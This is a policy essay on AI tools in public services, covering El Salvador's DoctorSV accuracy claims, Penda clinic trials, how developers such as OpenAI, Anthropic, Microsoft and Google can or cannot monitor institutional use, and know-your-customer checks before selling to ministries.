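When the app launched, Dinero attributed to Google Cloud the claim that the AI raised diagnostic accuracy above 90 per cent. About two weeks later, the app's director, Manuel Bello, said that doctors were right 55 per cent of the time on average and that AI could raise this to over 90 per cent. *With free prescriptions and 10,000 daily scheduled consultations* (El Salvador in English, 2025) reports that he cited unnamed medical studies for the 55 per cent figure. In December, Bukele claimed "a validated diagnostic accuracy of 93%", and *DoctorSV’s 93% Accuracy Positions El Salvador as a Global Benchmark* (El Salvador in English, 2025) repeated the claim. By April, officials were attributing the 93 per cent figure to "AI-supported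 trials", in the words of The Tico Times. No public document appears to explain who validated the figure or on which patients.

The figure can't have come from the only trial of the app on the public register, because that trial was not due to start until February 2026, two months after Bukele's announcement. MedPath's *Pragmatic Randomized Clinical Trial of AI-Assisted Telemedicine to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy* reproduces the entry. The government hospital that runs the app planned to study 180 doctors, switching the AI off for some and comparing their diagnoses with the others'. The entry lists the trial as not yet recruiting, but Stella Aslibekyan, an epidemiologist who appeared with Bukele in April, said it was under way. The trial does not seem to have reported results.

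The design is a reasonable start, since it has a proper comparison group. But it leaves out consultations that need urgent in-person care or a referral, where a mistake over video would be most dangerous. It also excludes follow-up visits, so it can provide little evidence about the chronic diseases in the second phase. Three experts will decide the correct diagnosis from the doctor's notes, and the trial will not measure whether patients recover. The AI helps take the history and suggests the diagnosis, so the notes may support its suggestion even when the patient's real problem went unmentioned. The Penda studies give good reason not to assume that better notes mean healthier patients.

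An accuracy figure also depends heavily on who decides which answers are right. When pairs of doctors rated the same Penda diagnosis on a five-point scale, their ratings differed by more than one point in about 31 per cent of cases.

MercoPress reported that the national ethics committee supervising the Salvadoran trial has "no known public profile". Outsiders can't tell whether the committee could stop a trial that the president has already praised on television, though it may do careful work in private. Supporters can also cite *Nationwide implementation of AI-assisted telemedicine in El Salvador* (Aslibekyan, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026), a letter in a medical journal, but it is not an independent evaluation because Bello co-wrote it.

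#### The doctors' objections

The government dismissed about 7,700 health workers in 2025, including doctors and nurses in primary care. Alvarado and Reyes describe the app as one of the government's main ways of replacing thousands of them, after spending cuts that the International Monetary Fund had prescribed. Bello said in November 2025 that AI would never replace the doctor. Both statements could be true, because doctors work for the app, and a doctor working by video can replace one at a village clinic.

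Rafael Aguirre, secretary of a doctors' union, argues that doctors who don't examine patients in person may miss complications or find them late. Iván Solano, president of El Salvador's medical college, told the BBC "We don't disagree with DoctorSV", in an interview quoted in Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026). He accepts that the app may help some people immediately, but objects that it gets priority for money and supplies and relies on a loan. At the launch, CAF's manager for social development had said that El Salvador achieved all this "without compromising public finances", according to CAF's *El Salvador launches DoctorSV, a pioneering digital health system in the world* (2025).

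Díaz Díaz reports that in October 2026 doctors who work for the app complained of verbal abuse, shortened breaks and threats to their contracts. If they are right, this is a safety problem as well as a labour dispute, because the doctor is the human who checks Gemini's suggestions, and someone who fears losing their job for working slowly has a reason to accept the first plausible diagnosis.

Google's account mentions none of this. Gupta and Eddé write that El Salvador had too few doctors and that the app "is closing the gap". They praise its data security and report that 97 per cent of users are satisfied, but give no accuracy figure and describe no evaluation. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for either, because patients in the Penda trial were equally satisfied whether or not their officer had the tool, even though the panel found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of officers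 who had it.

Google helped build this system and promotes it as an example for other countries, so it has more influence than a company that only sells API access. Google could have asked for the trial's results before supporting a second phase.

### What does it cost to withhold these tools?

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 per cent of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries occur among people who had already sought care. Many of these people needed someone to notice what was wrong, and AI Consult is meant to help with that. The model costs about four cents per patient.

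In the first Penda study, a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool. The software ran silently on that group's visits to allow a comparison. It produced several red warnings that called for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. The reviewers thought that acting on the warnings might have prevented the death.

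An infant with low oxygen levels died in the other group. The tool had recommended oxygen, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw the warnings, which did not yet appear reliably. Although the first death is a reason to supply such tools, the second is a reason to check that they work on the clinic's own computers before relying on them.

Supporters can also argue that the trial's uncertain result is no reason to wait. If its central estimate is right, the tool would prevent about 2,000 treatment failures a year across Penda's 400,000 visits. The plausible range runs from preventing 5,200 to causing 400. Refusing to supply a clinic until the benefit is certain also puts the clinic's patients at risk. Strict conditions would exclude the clinics with the fewest staff, whose patients have the fewest alternatives.

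This argument is strong for Penda but weaker for a clinic that lacks Penda's records, laboratory and coaches. Such a clinic probably makes more mistakes, so the tool has more to correct, as Agweyu and colleagues point out. But in Penda's first month, before the coaching, the tool had no clear effect on diagnosis or treatment. A clinic with a poor internet connection and a long queue might benefit even less, and money spent on the tool could have gone on nurses or oxygen. Trials in other settings would help, and Abaluck (2026) has registered one with community health workers at two Nigerian clinics, in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* Okumu (2026), a surgeon in Nairobi, believes that AI could narrow the gap in African primary care, but warns against "premature celebration" while the evidence is incomplete, in *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence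 says proceed carefully*.

In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon1000, a plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. They committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support. They do not appear to have published any results or a plan for measuring whether patients benefit.

The organisers of a programme this size could answer the question that Penda's trial was too small to settle. If each clinic saw only 20 patients a day, 1,000 clinics would see 100,000 in five days. The clinics can't all start at once, so the organisers could draw lots to decide which go first, then compare deaths and hospital admissions at those clinics with those at clinics still waiting. Collecting reliable records would be expensive, but nobody would have to wait longer for the tool than the rollout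 already required.

In El Salvador, the argument that these models help where health workers are scarce is harder to assess, because the government dismissed many of the workers the app helps to replace. A villager whose local clinic has lost its doctor is probably better off with a video call than with nothing. But if the app made it easier to dismiss that doctor, the fair comparison is with the care the doctor would have given.

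## Can a developer see how an institution uses its model?

Outsiders know little about how doctors in El Salvador or detectives in Maharashtra use their AI tools. A developer often cannot read the requests sent to its model either. Some customers' contracts prevent the developer from storing them, some cloud hosts don't pass them on, and an institution that runs a downloaded model sends the developer nothing. Even a developer that kept every request could seldom tell from them whether anyone had checked the model's answers.

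### From a stored request to a warning

A developer usually starts monitoring by storing requests and answers. When a benefits office sends a payslip to a model through OpenAI's API, for example, OpenAI by default keeps the request and the answer for up to 30 days. It may also keep the results from classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as violence.

Microsoft has published a fairly full account of the next steps. Its classifiers score what customers send and receive, and other software looks for patterns over time, such as repeated attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. If a pattern looks suspicious, another AI model may review a sample of the text, and a Microsoft employee may read it if that model's confidence score is too low. Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed abuse. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before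 Microsoft suspends access, except in severe or repeated cases.

No Anthropic employee can read stored conversations by default, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, automated systems have flagged it. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

Anthropic stores requests to its most capable models because software can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests. Anthropic gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Some administrative harm is also visible only across many requests. One draft letter stopping a benefit looks ordinary, but a jump from 50 such letters a night to 3,000 might prompt questions.

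A developer can also study patterns of use without having a person read the text. Software can label each request by topic, remove names and report only totals for groups large enough to hide any individual. Google Cloud analyses how people use one specialised model by turning customers' text into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping runs of words that software can compare. A summary might show that one account drafts 40,000 benefit suspensions a month. The developer could then question that customer, though it would not know which suspensions were wrong. None of the big companies appears to use summaries for this purpose.

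### What each access route removes

With OpenAI's approval, a customer can replace the 30-day default with Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both keep the customer's prompts and the model's answers out of the monitoring logs, though OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. Automated checks continue under zero retention, but they have traditionally evaluated each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Checks done this way would not detect the jump from 50 letters to 3,000.

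Public bodies outside the United States have a particular reason to want these exemptions, because OpenAI lets a customer store its data in India or Britain only if the customer has one. An Indian police force that bought directly from OpenAI and wanted to keep victims' files in India would therefore need an exemption, which would also keep the files out of OpenAI's ordinary logs. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, after written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", but that probably wouldn't include a series of wrongly stopped benefit payments.

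Anthropic tightened its data retention rules in June 2026 and now keeps requests to its most capable models for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that it added Claude Fable 5.2 to this group in November. Zero retention remains available for its other models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this policy with OpenAI's promise to serve advanced models without keeping business customers' data. Anthropic has since offered some customers a temporary exemption, which runs until 31 December 2026 on Amazon's cloud. Companies that compete for customers such as hospitals and banks have a commercial reason to promise to look at less of their data.

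A cloud host can prevent a developer from seeing how its model is used. Microsoft states that prompts sent to OpenAI's models on Azure "are NOT available to OpenAI". If detectives using MahaCrimeOS AI asked it to profile people in ways that OpenAI forbids, only Microsoft could notice. When customers use Claude through Azure, Microsoft says, Anthropic runs the model and processes the data. A police force could therefore change which company can monitor its use by choosing a different model from the same catalogue.

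InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Amazon has changed this since June. It now keeps the prompts and outputs and does not share them with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Amazon staff may review what classifiers flag.

Google's and Anthropic's documents conflict on how data is handled on Google's cloud. Google Cloud tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, while Anthropic states that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's software examines the data there. Securosis, a security research firm, suggested a similar explanation for conflicting statements about Amazon in June. A welfare office would struggle to tell claimants exactly who could read their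 files.

The table shows the usual position on several routes, leaving aside suspected child abuse images and special arrangements.

| Route | What the developer or host stores for monitoring | Whose staff may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, default terms | Requests and answers, up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's API, zero retention | No text | Nobody |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | A sample of flagged text | Microsoft |
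| Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic | Everything, at least 30 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 on Amazon Bedrock | Everything, up to 30 days | Amazon |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon Bedrock | Nothing | Nobody |
| Most Gemini models, Google Cloud's online terms | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google |
| Most Gemini models, Google Cloud Master Agreement | Nothing by default | Nobody |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Nobody |

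Exemptions tend to go to customers that are large or handle sensitive data. Google exempts customers that have signed a master agreement, and Microsoft considers requests only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. Neither test measures how well anyone supervises the customer, so a ministry with no court oversight could probably qualify more easily than a village clinic.

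A developer cannot see how an institution uses weights it has downloaded. The developer has only its written rules, and often lacks even those. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 21.2 per cent of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had documentation that mentioned a usage policy. Affected people are not always worse off when the developer cannot see how its model is used. The researchers who tested Colorado's Llama-based tool learned far more about it than Meta could have from stored requests.

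### Most flags would be false alarms

Where a developer can monitor, it still has to decide what a flag means. Suppose it has 100,000 institutional accounts and 100 of them break its rules. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the offenders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. These invented figures describe a very good classifier, yet it flags 95 offenders and 999 innocent institutions:

0.95 × 100 = 95

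0.01 × 99,900 = 999

95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087

Only about 9 per cent of the flagged accounts have done anything wrong. Innocent accounts outnumber offenders so heavily that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces most of the flags. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Assumption | Offenders flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
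| Original example | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 accounts break the rules instead of 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| Classifier catches 5% of offenders instead of 95% | 5 | 999 | 0.5% |

If the developer automatically cut off every flagged account in the original example, it would stop 95 offenders and take the tool away from 999 other institutions, perhaps including clinics in the middle of a working day. The developer therefore needs people to check flagged accounts first. At two hours per account, checking all 1,094 would take about 2,200 hours, a little more than one employee's working year, which a large developer can easily afford. Zero retention is a harder problem, because reviewers would have no text to read, and Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

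Public institutions would probably get a disproportionate number of false flags. On its public sector blog, AWS acknowledges that safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need, citing police analysts who read threats and health workers who process notes about people in crisis. The analysts' routine work could repeatedly trigger a violence classifier.

Warnings can also fail to reach the institution. Amazon sends its questions to the email address on the customer's account and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If that address belongs to an integrator who set up a small office's system and then moved on, the office might learn of the problem only when the system stops working.

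### What happens after the answer

The last row of the table is probably the most realistic for welfare decisions, because companies have not built their classifiers to detect unfair decisions. Microsoft's filters mainly cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Anthropic's new monitoring system for businesses looks for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen passwords. A polite letter that wrongly stops someone's benefit fits none of these categories.

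A developer could train a classifier to recognise benefit suspensions, but recognising mistaken ones is much harder. Although a careful reader of the stored request might notice that a payslip covered two months, the developer would have to redo the office's casework to find such errors reliably.

The more serious gap is that the developer's logs may not show what people did with the answer. Suppose two offices send the same payslip and receive the same wrong draft. A clerk in one office opens the payslip, corrects the figure and keeps paying, while a clerk in the other signs the draft, and the claimant gets a letter that doesn't explain how to appeal. The logs for the two offices could be identical, because the correction, the signature and the letter all happened in software that the developer doesn't run. In Colorado, the researchers could count the unchanged drafts only because they also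 had the final versions.

AI agents could narrow this gap somewhat. If the model itself issues the command to stop a payment, the request log may include that command and show that it followed the draft within seconds. But the office's software might hold the command until a clerk approves it, and the log might not record the approval.

A developer or host may not know which office is using a model. Microsoft explained in 2024 that its abuse monitoring works at the level of a customer's Azure resource, not the individual user. An integrator that serves 50 benefits offices through one resource could look like a single customer. An identity check on the integrator would not show which of the 50 had stopped reviewing its drafts.

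A claimant may also take weeks to discover that a decision was wrong and months to win an appeal. By then, a log kept for only 30 days will usually have been deleted, unless someone flagged the case at the time.

Monitoring is weakest against an institution that wants to evade it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already run, but it rated none as adequate against a highly capable, uncooperative state that operates the model.

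### Who should read a claimant's file?

A claimant who gives a welfare office a payslip has not agreed to let an employee of a technology company, perhaps in another country, read it. The claimant also cannot easily withhold the payslip, because the office will not pay without it. Medical notes and police statements are even more sensitive, and police statements may describe people who never dealt with the institution.

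Businesses make similar objections. InfoQ (2026) quotes someone who works with Dutch financial firms as saying that a big bank there does not allow Anthropic's models through Microsoft's cloud because of how that service handles data. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the policy. Microsoft's large legal staff needed time to decide whether the terms were safe, so a county benefits office can hardly be expected to decide alone.

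Governments outside the United States also worry about American access to their data. Securosis argued in June that giving Anthropic access to data on Amazon's cloud put that data within reach of the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Amazon's decision to keep the data itself removes Anthropic from the arrangement, but the Act still applies because Amazon is also an American company.

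These are good reasons not to have developers read files routinely. Access logs and small review teams reduce the risk of snooping, but they don't protect the files from a foreign government's lawful demand. The reasons apply much less to totals that identify nobody. Institutions with worse motives can also raise the same objection. The contract terms that stop strangers from reading a patient's test results also prevent the developer from noticing that a ministry uses the model to pick out the government's critics.

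### Records that the institution keeps

An institution can keep detailed records without sending them to a developer. Google's cloud can save requests and answers to a database table that the customer controls. But this feature is off by default, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* tells customers who want zero retention to leave it off. If an office does so to protect claimants, it may have no copy of the model's answers to its staff, unless the casework product keeps one.

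Besides the developer's own records, a useful audit log would include the model's draft, the documents the clerk opened, any changes, the final letter and the result of any appeal. The office would need to keep the log at least until the time for appeals had passed, and store it so that staff could not edit it undetected after a complaint.

New products from Anthropic and OpenAI show that a developer can run automated monitoring on records it does not hold. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores activity data in the customer's cloud account and sends alerts to the customer. More than 100 organisations, including some in the public sector, helped design it. The system should work well if someone stole a hospital employee's password, but it would be much less useful if the hospital's managers were breaking the rules, because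 they would receive the alert.

OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, deals with that problem better. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI also learns the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act. OpenAI could in principle add a category for benefit decisions that no one reviews. To detect them, the system would need information from the casework software as well as the requests, and the institution would have to agree to supply it.

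Outcome statistics would require less access. Suppose an office reported that in one month the model proposed 4,000 suspensions, clerks changed 40 of them, the median review took nine seconds, and claimants won 180 of the 300 appeals decided. The developer would learn more from these figures than from 4,000 stored requests, without seeing any names, and would have a strong reason to ask how the clerks were reviewing the suspensions.

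These figures can also mislead. Clerks might change few drafts because the drafts are good, and the people who appeal may have unusually strong cases. A low number of appeals could mean that decisions are fair or that nobody explained how to challenge them. An auditor could check a random sample of files, including those of people who never appealed. If 30 of 200 suspensions were wrong, the auditor could report that rate to the developer without sharing the files. Michigan's auditor general did this kind of work on the state's fraud findings, but only after people had been harmed.

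Incident reports are cheaper than audits and could arrive sooner. An office that found the two-month payslip error could describe it to the developer, using a made-up payslip in place of the claimant's. The developer could then test for the fault and warn other customers. Ansari looks for lessons in aviation safety reporting and in pharmacovigilance, the tracking of side effects after a drug goes on sale. But both rely on people to report problems, and an office that expects the developer to end its access for admitting a mistake will probably report very few.

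An institution with something to hide may supply false statistics and choose a friendly auditor, which makes information from outside the institution more important. For example, journalists revealed how Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud. Affected people can also provide information if they know which developer to contact. A claimant who sends a developer the letter announcing the end of a benefit has chosen to share it, which removes much of the privacy problem in that case. If the claimant agrees to be identified, the developer could ask the benefits office for an explanation. It could also look for similar complaints from the same area.

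## Can developers check an institution before giving it access?

A claimant's complaint reaches the developer only after the harm, but the developer can also question an institution before selling to it. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules have long required banks to check their customers in this way. AI companies have started to do the same, but mostly to establish who a customer is. They rarely ask whether a welfare office or health ministry can supervise the model it wants to buy.

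### What banks have to ask

American law requires banks to identify their customers, assess how risky each one is, examine the risky ones more closely, keep monitoring them and report suspicious activity to the government. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owner, whom the Bank for International Settlements defines as the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. Otherwise a criminal could open an account in the name of a shell company.

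These rules achieved little at first. Regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their payments to stay below that amount. The system is also expensive. Financial institutions worldwide spent an estimated $274 billion in 2022 to comply with rules against financial crime.

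The closest parallel to a developer supplying an institution is a bank that serves another bank. A New York bank that handles payments for a small foreign bank does not deal with that bank's customers, much as a developer does not deal with an institution's claimants. An international standard, set out in CFATF's *FATF Recommendation 13*, requires the bank providing the service to assess the other bank's controls against money laundering, use public information to judge how well the authorities supervise that bank, and get approval for the relationship from its own senior managers. The standard therefore covers both the served bank's capacity and its accountability.

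### From banks to computing power

Egan and Heim proposed that the American government require companies that rent out computing power to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Microsoft had already called for something similar. The checks would apply only to customers using about as much computation as it took to train GPT-4, a level that only a handful of models had reached in 2023. The provider would identify the customer and its owners, ask broadly what the computation was for, watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim acknowledged that a provider would struggle to verify a stated purpose, and that a customer might avoid the checks by splitting a large project into pieces, as bank customers do with payments.

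Their scheme covers the training of new models but not how institutions use finished ones, so a benefits office would never come near a training threshold. Ansari points out that checks on use would be harder to run, because training involves large, identifiable customers and long jobs, while use involves huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software.

Little of this has become law. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reported that final rules were due by the end of that year. But AGORA, an archive of AI policy, lists the rule as not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry based on a copy from March 2025. No final version seems to have followed.

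The US government has gone further with chips. A January 2025 rule on the supply of advanced chips came with a know-your-customer (KYC) vetting form, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). A year later, the Commerce Department agreed to consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, under several conditions. The exporter must certify, for example, that the recipient will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). The department then withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

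The operator of a Chinese data centre may therefore have to find out who is renting its processors. None of these rules requires a model developer to ask a hospital who will check the model's output.

### How OpenAI dropped its checks and brought some back

OpenAI used to review what its customers were building. According to its record of policy changes, it published detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021 and reorganised them a year later into a process called App Review. Companies submitted their applications and waited for approval. On 25 October 2022, OpenAI began letting them go ahead as soon as they had submitted, provided they followed its policies. Two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register and relied on monitoring instead. It released ChatGPT at the end of November.

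Reviewing every customer would be expensive. Suppose a developer has 100,000 institutional customers and spends ten hours on each. That is a million hours, or about 500 full-time staff for a year. But if only 3 per cent of them want help with decisions about benefits, policing or medical treatment, reviewing that group takes 30,000 hours, or about 15 staff. Cost is a good reason not to review every customer, but it hardly justifies skipping the small group whose mistakes do the most harm.

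OpenAI has since brought back review for part of that group. By October 2025, it required approval for national security and intelligence uses. Its policy that took effect in November 2026 extended this requirement to law enforcement and to any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. Without approval, such a service could pass a model to customers OpenAI had never heard of.

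The rule on resale does not apply to a company just because it builds a model into a feature of its own product. Such a company could therefore sell casework software to 50 benefits offices without OpenAI reviewing the company or the offices.

### OpenAI's principles for national security partners

OpenAI's Principles for National Security Partnerships explain how the company chooses government partners in national security and law enforcement. OpenAI expects to work with the United States and its allies, but being an ally is not enough. It also considers democratic governance, human rights, the strength of the legal framework, meaningful oversight, and the risks of the particular project. It concedes that some important allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For those allies, strategic alignment may be a factor but should not be decisive.

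These are sensible criteria, but OpenAI does not explain how it weighs them against one another, so an ally with weak courts and a useful military base could pass or fail. OpenAI expects its decisions to build up "case law", but it promises to share these precedents only within the company. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check whether similar cases get similar treatment, as they can with published court judgments.

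Whoever the partner is, OpenAI rules out four kinds of use:

- mass domestic surveillance, including retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights
- high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, such as automated findings that someone meets the legal standard for arrest
- the use of force without such judgment
- evasion of the law, elections or official oversight

In its most demanding passage, OpenAI writes that it should not deploy powerful systems where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use". It also writes that high-risk projects should give government oversight officials the authority, expertise and access to see how the technology is used. Taken literally, this would stop a sale to an interior ministry that answers to nobody. But OpenAI does not define an "appropriate actor", so the ministry might put forward its own inspector, whom the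 minister can dismiss.

Most welfare and health work falls outside these principles. A health ministry must follow the general usage policy, including its rule on human review, but does not need OpenAI's approval for ordinary health work. OpenAI can fairly argue that police and armies have powers of coercion that a clinic lacks. But a patient wrongly refused dialysis may die, and the principles themselves classify denying someone an essential service as a high-stakes decision.

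The customers also get different amounts of help. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, its engineers with security clearance will work alongside the American military. A health ministry with no engineers of its own probably needs that kind of help more, but the usage policy doesn't offer it.

### What Anthropic verifies

Anthropic asks some organisations to prove their identity. Its *Identity verification on Claude* lists a legal name, an address and a business registration number, plus photo identification for the person applying. The company is introducing these checks for only a few uses so far.

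Anthropic also restricts customers by location and ownership. Since September 2025 it has refused companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by firms based in places where it does not offer its products, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) warns that authoritarian governments can force such companies to share data or help intelligence services. Under these rules Anthropic learns who controls a customer, which is useful if the worry is espionage, but not whether a hospital's staff read the model's drafts.

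Anthropic asks much harder questions of customers that want to use Claude for cybersecurity work that its safeguards normally block. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers of access. To qualify for the middle tier, a government team that tests computer systems by attacking them must name its leader and give its approximate size. It must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. It must also prove its competence, for instance with professional certificates or a redacted report of past work.

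Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It generally requires these customers to let it retain data, and it can withdraw access if it sees policy violations. Approval covers only a customer's own systems, so a security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs separate approval for each service it sells. Anthropic aims to decide on middle-tier applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews.

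With small changes, this process would suit a benefits office. Anthropic could ask who reviews the drafts, what training they have, and who can stop the system. Anthropic already requires a qualified reviewer for benefits decisions, but its usage policy does not require the office to prove it has one before starting.

Developers decide which customers to check most closely partly by what a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that the main companies' safety frameworks set out what a developer must do as its models become more capable, but contain little about who may obtain those capabilities. It proposes tiers of access based on the same capability thresholds. Those tiers would help against cyberattacks, but a model with no dangerous capabilities can still misread a payslip in a welfare claim. For welfare and health, the decision the model influences is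 a better guide than its capabilities to how closely to check the customer.

### A health ministry applies

Suppose a health ministry wants a model to read doctors' referral letters and recommend which patients should see a specialist first. About a fifth of the letters are in the country's second language. An integrator will supply the software.

A developer can check a ministry's identity quickly. The ministry passes if it exists, is in a country the developer serves, employs the official who signed the form, and isn't on a sanctions list or owned by a foreign company.

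A check on the ministry's ability to oversee the model covers five other subjects. The ministry has a reassuring answer for each, but each answer needs a follow-up question.

| Subject | The ministry's answer | What the follow-up reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in local languages | The model recognised 94% of 300 old urgent cases | It recognised 97.5% in the main language and 80% in the second |
| Named reviewers | Four nurses check every recommendation | They have 84 seconds per letter |
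| Appeals | Patients can write to a complaints office | Nobody tells patients that a model helped rank them |
| Audit rights | The national audit office inspects the ministry | The integrator's contract keeps auditors away from the software |
| Power to switch off | The head of IT can stop the system in minutes | The clerks who used to sort the letters have moved to other jobs |

The language problem did not show in the overall test score because only 60 of the 300 letters were in the second language. The model missed 12 of those and 6 of the other 240. The plausible range for the share missed is about 12 to 32 per cent in the second language and 1 to 5 per cent in the main one, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few letters. A patient who speaks the second language could wait months because of a missed letter, and a nurse with 84 seconds might not notice the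 mistake.

The 84 seconds come from dividing four seven-hour shifts among 1,200 letters a day. If the ministry began with one district that receives 300 letters a day, the same nurses would have more than five and a half minutes for each letter.

The developer could approve the model for one district and the main language, rather than refuse or sell to the whole country. Nurses would sort the other letters as they do now. Before launch, the ministry would have to tell patients about the model and how to challenge their place in the queue, change the contract to admit auditors, and keep enough clerks to go back to sorting by hand. The system could expand once the results justified it. This kind of condition can work, as the accuracy target in Nevada's contract did.

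A different ministry might have excellent tests and plenty of nurses but no independent auditor and a complaints office that always sides with the minister. More time or training would not fix that. The developer could decline the sale or limit the ministry to uses that don't involve decisions about individuals, such as translating public health leaflets.

The integrator could do much of the checking, since it deals with the ministry directly. Similarly, international banking guidance does not require a bank that serves another bank to investigate each of that bank's customers (Financial Stability Board, 2016). A developer could examine how an integrator vets institutions, then check a few of them itself. The developer would need to choose which ones, because an integrator asked for examples will probably send its best.

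### Should a company be doing this?

A health minister who answers to voters might well resent having an American company assess the ministry's appeals procedure. OpenAI admits that it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body", and argues that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI. But a developer that asks how the ministry will use its model is judging one use of its own product, and the minister remains free to buy another model or none.

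This reply works well for language tests and staffing, which are facts about the project. Appeals and audits are more awkward, because the developer has to judge the country's institutions. To limit its discretion, the developer could rely on published findings by courts, auditors and ombudsmen, much as banks under Recommendation 13 judge the quality of supervision from public information. It should also publish its criteria and give the ministry reasons for a refusal.

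The danger for poor countries is more serious. Large banks have cut off small foreign banks because of the cost and risk of checking them, a practice known as de-risking. By 2016 it was so common that the Financial Stability Board was coordinating an international plan to address it. A developer could easily do the same to small health ministries, which bring in little revenue and take a long time to assess. Patients in these countries may also have the most to gain from a second opinion like the one Penda's clinicians get in Nairobi.

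The guidance the board describes calls for extra checks in proportion to the risk. A clinic that wants help translating leaflets should have to prove almost nothing, while one that wants a model to rank patients should have to show test results. Developers can also accept different kinds of proof. For example, Anthropic lets smaller cybersecurity firms without the usual accreditations offer other evidence, such as two certified testers and a recent client reference. A developer that helped one ministry build a test in a local language could share the test with every clinic that uses that language, so the poorest customers would not each have to pay for their own.

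Some institutions would fail the test, and their patients would go without the tool. If the model misses a fifth of urgent cases in their language, those patients may be better off without it. But refusing access only because nobody had time to run the test would be much harder to defend.

Commercial interest could distort the checks in either direction. A developer loses money by refusing a large customer, and it may be tempted to present a decision that suits its business as a matter of principle. Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for its ownership rule, national security and the risk that Chinese companies would use its models to build competing ones. The commercial reason doesn't make the security reason false, and the rule also carried a financial risk for Anthropic, since it could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled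 firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). But outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

A developer could reduce this bias by taking the decision away from its sales staff and publishing how many applications it refuses, by type of institution and country. An independent assessor paid from a common fund would be better still, because neither the developer nor the ministry would be its client. In the early history of banking KYC, most banks ignored a legal duty until a regulator fined one of them, which is reason to doubt that voluntary promises will be enough.

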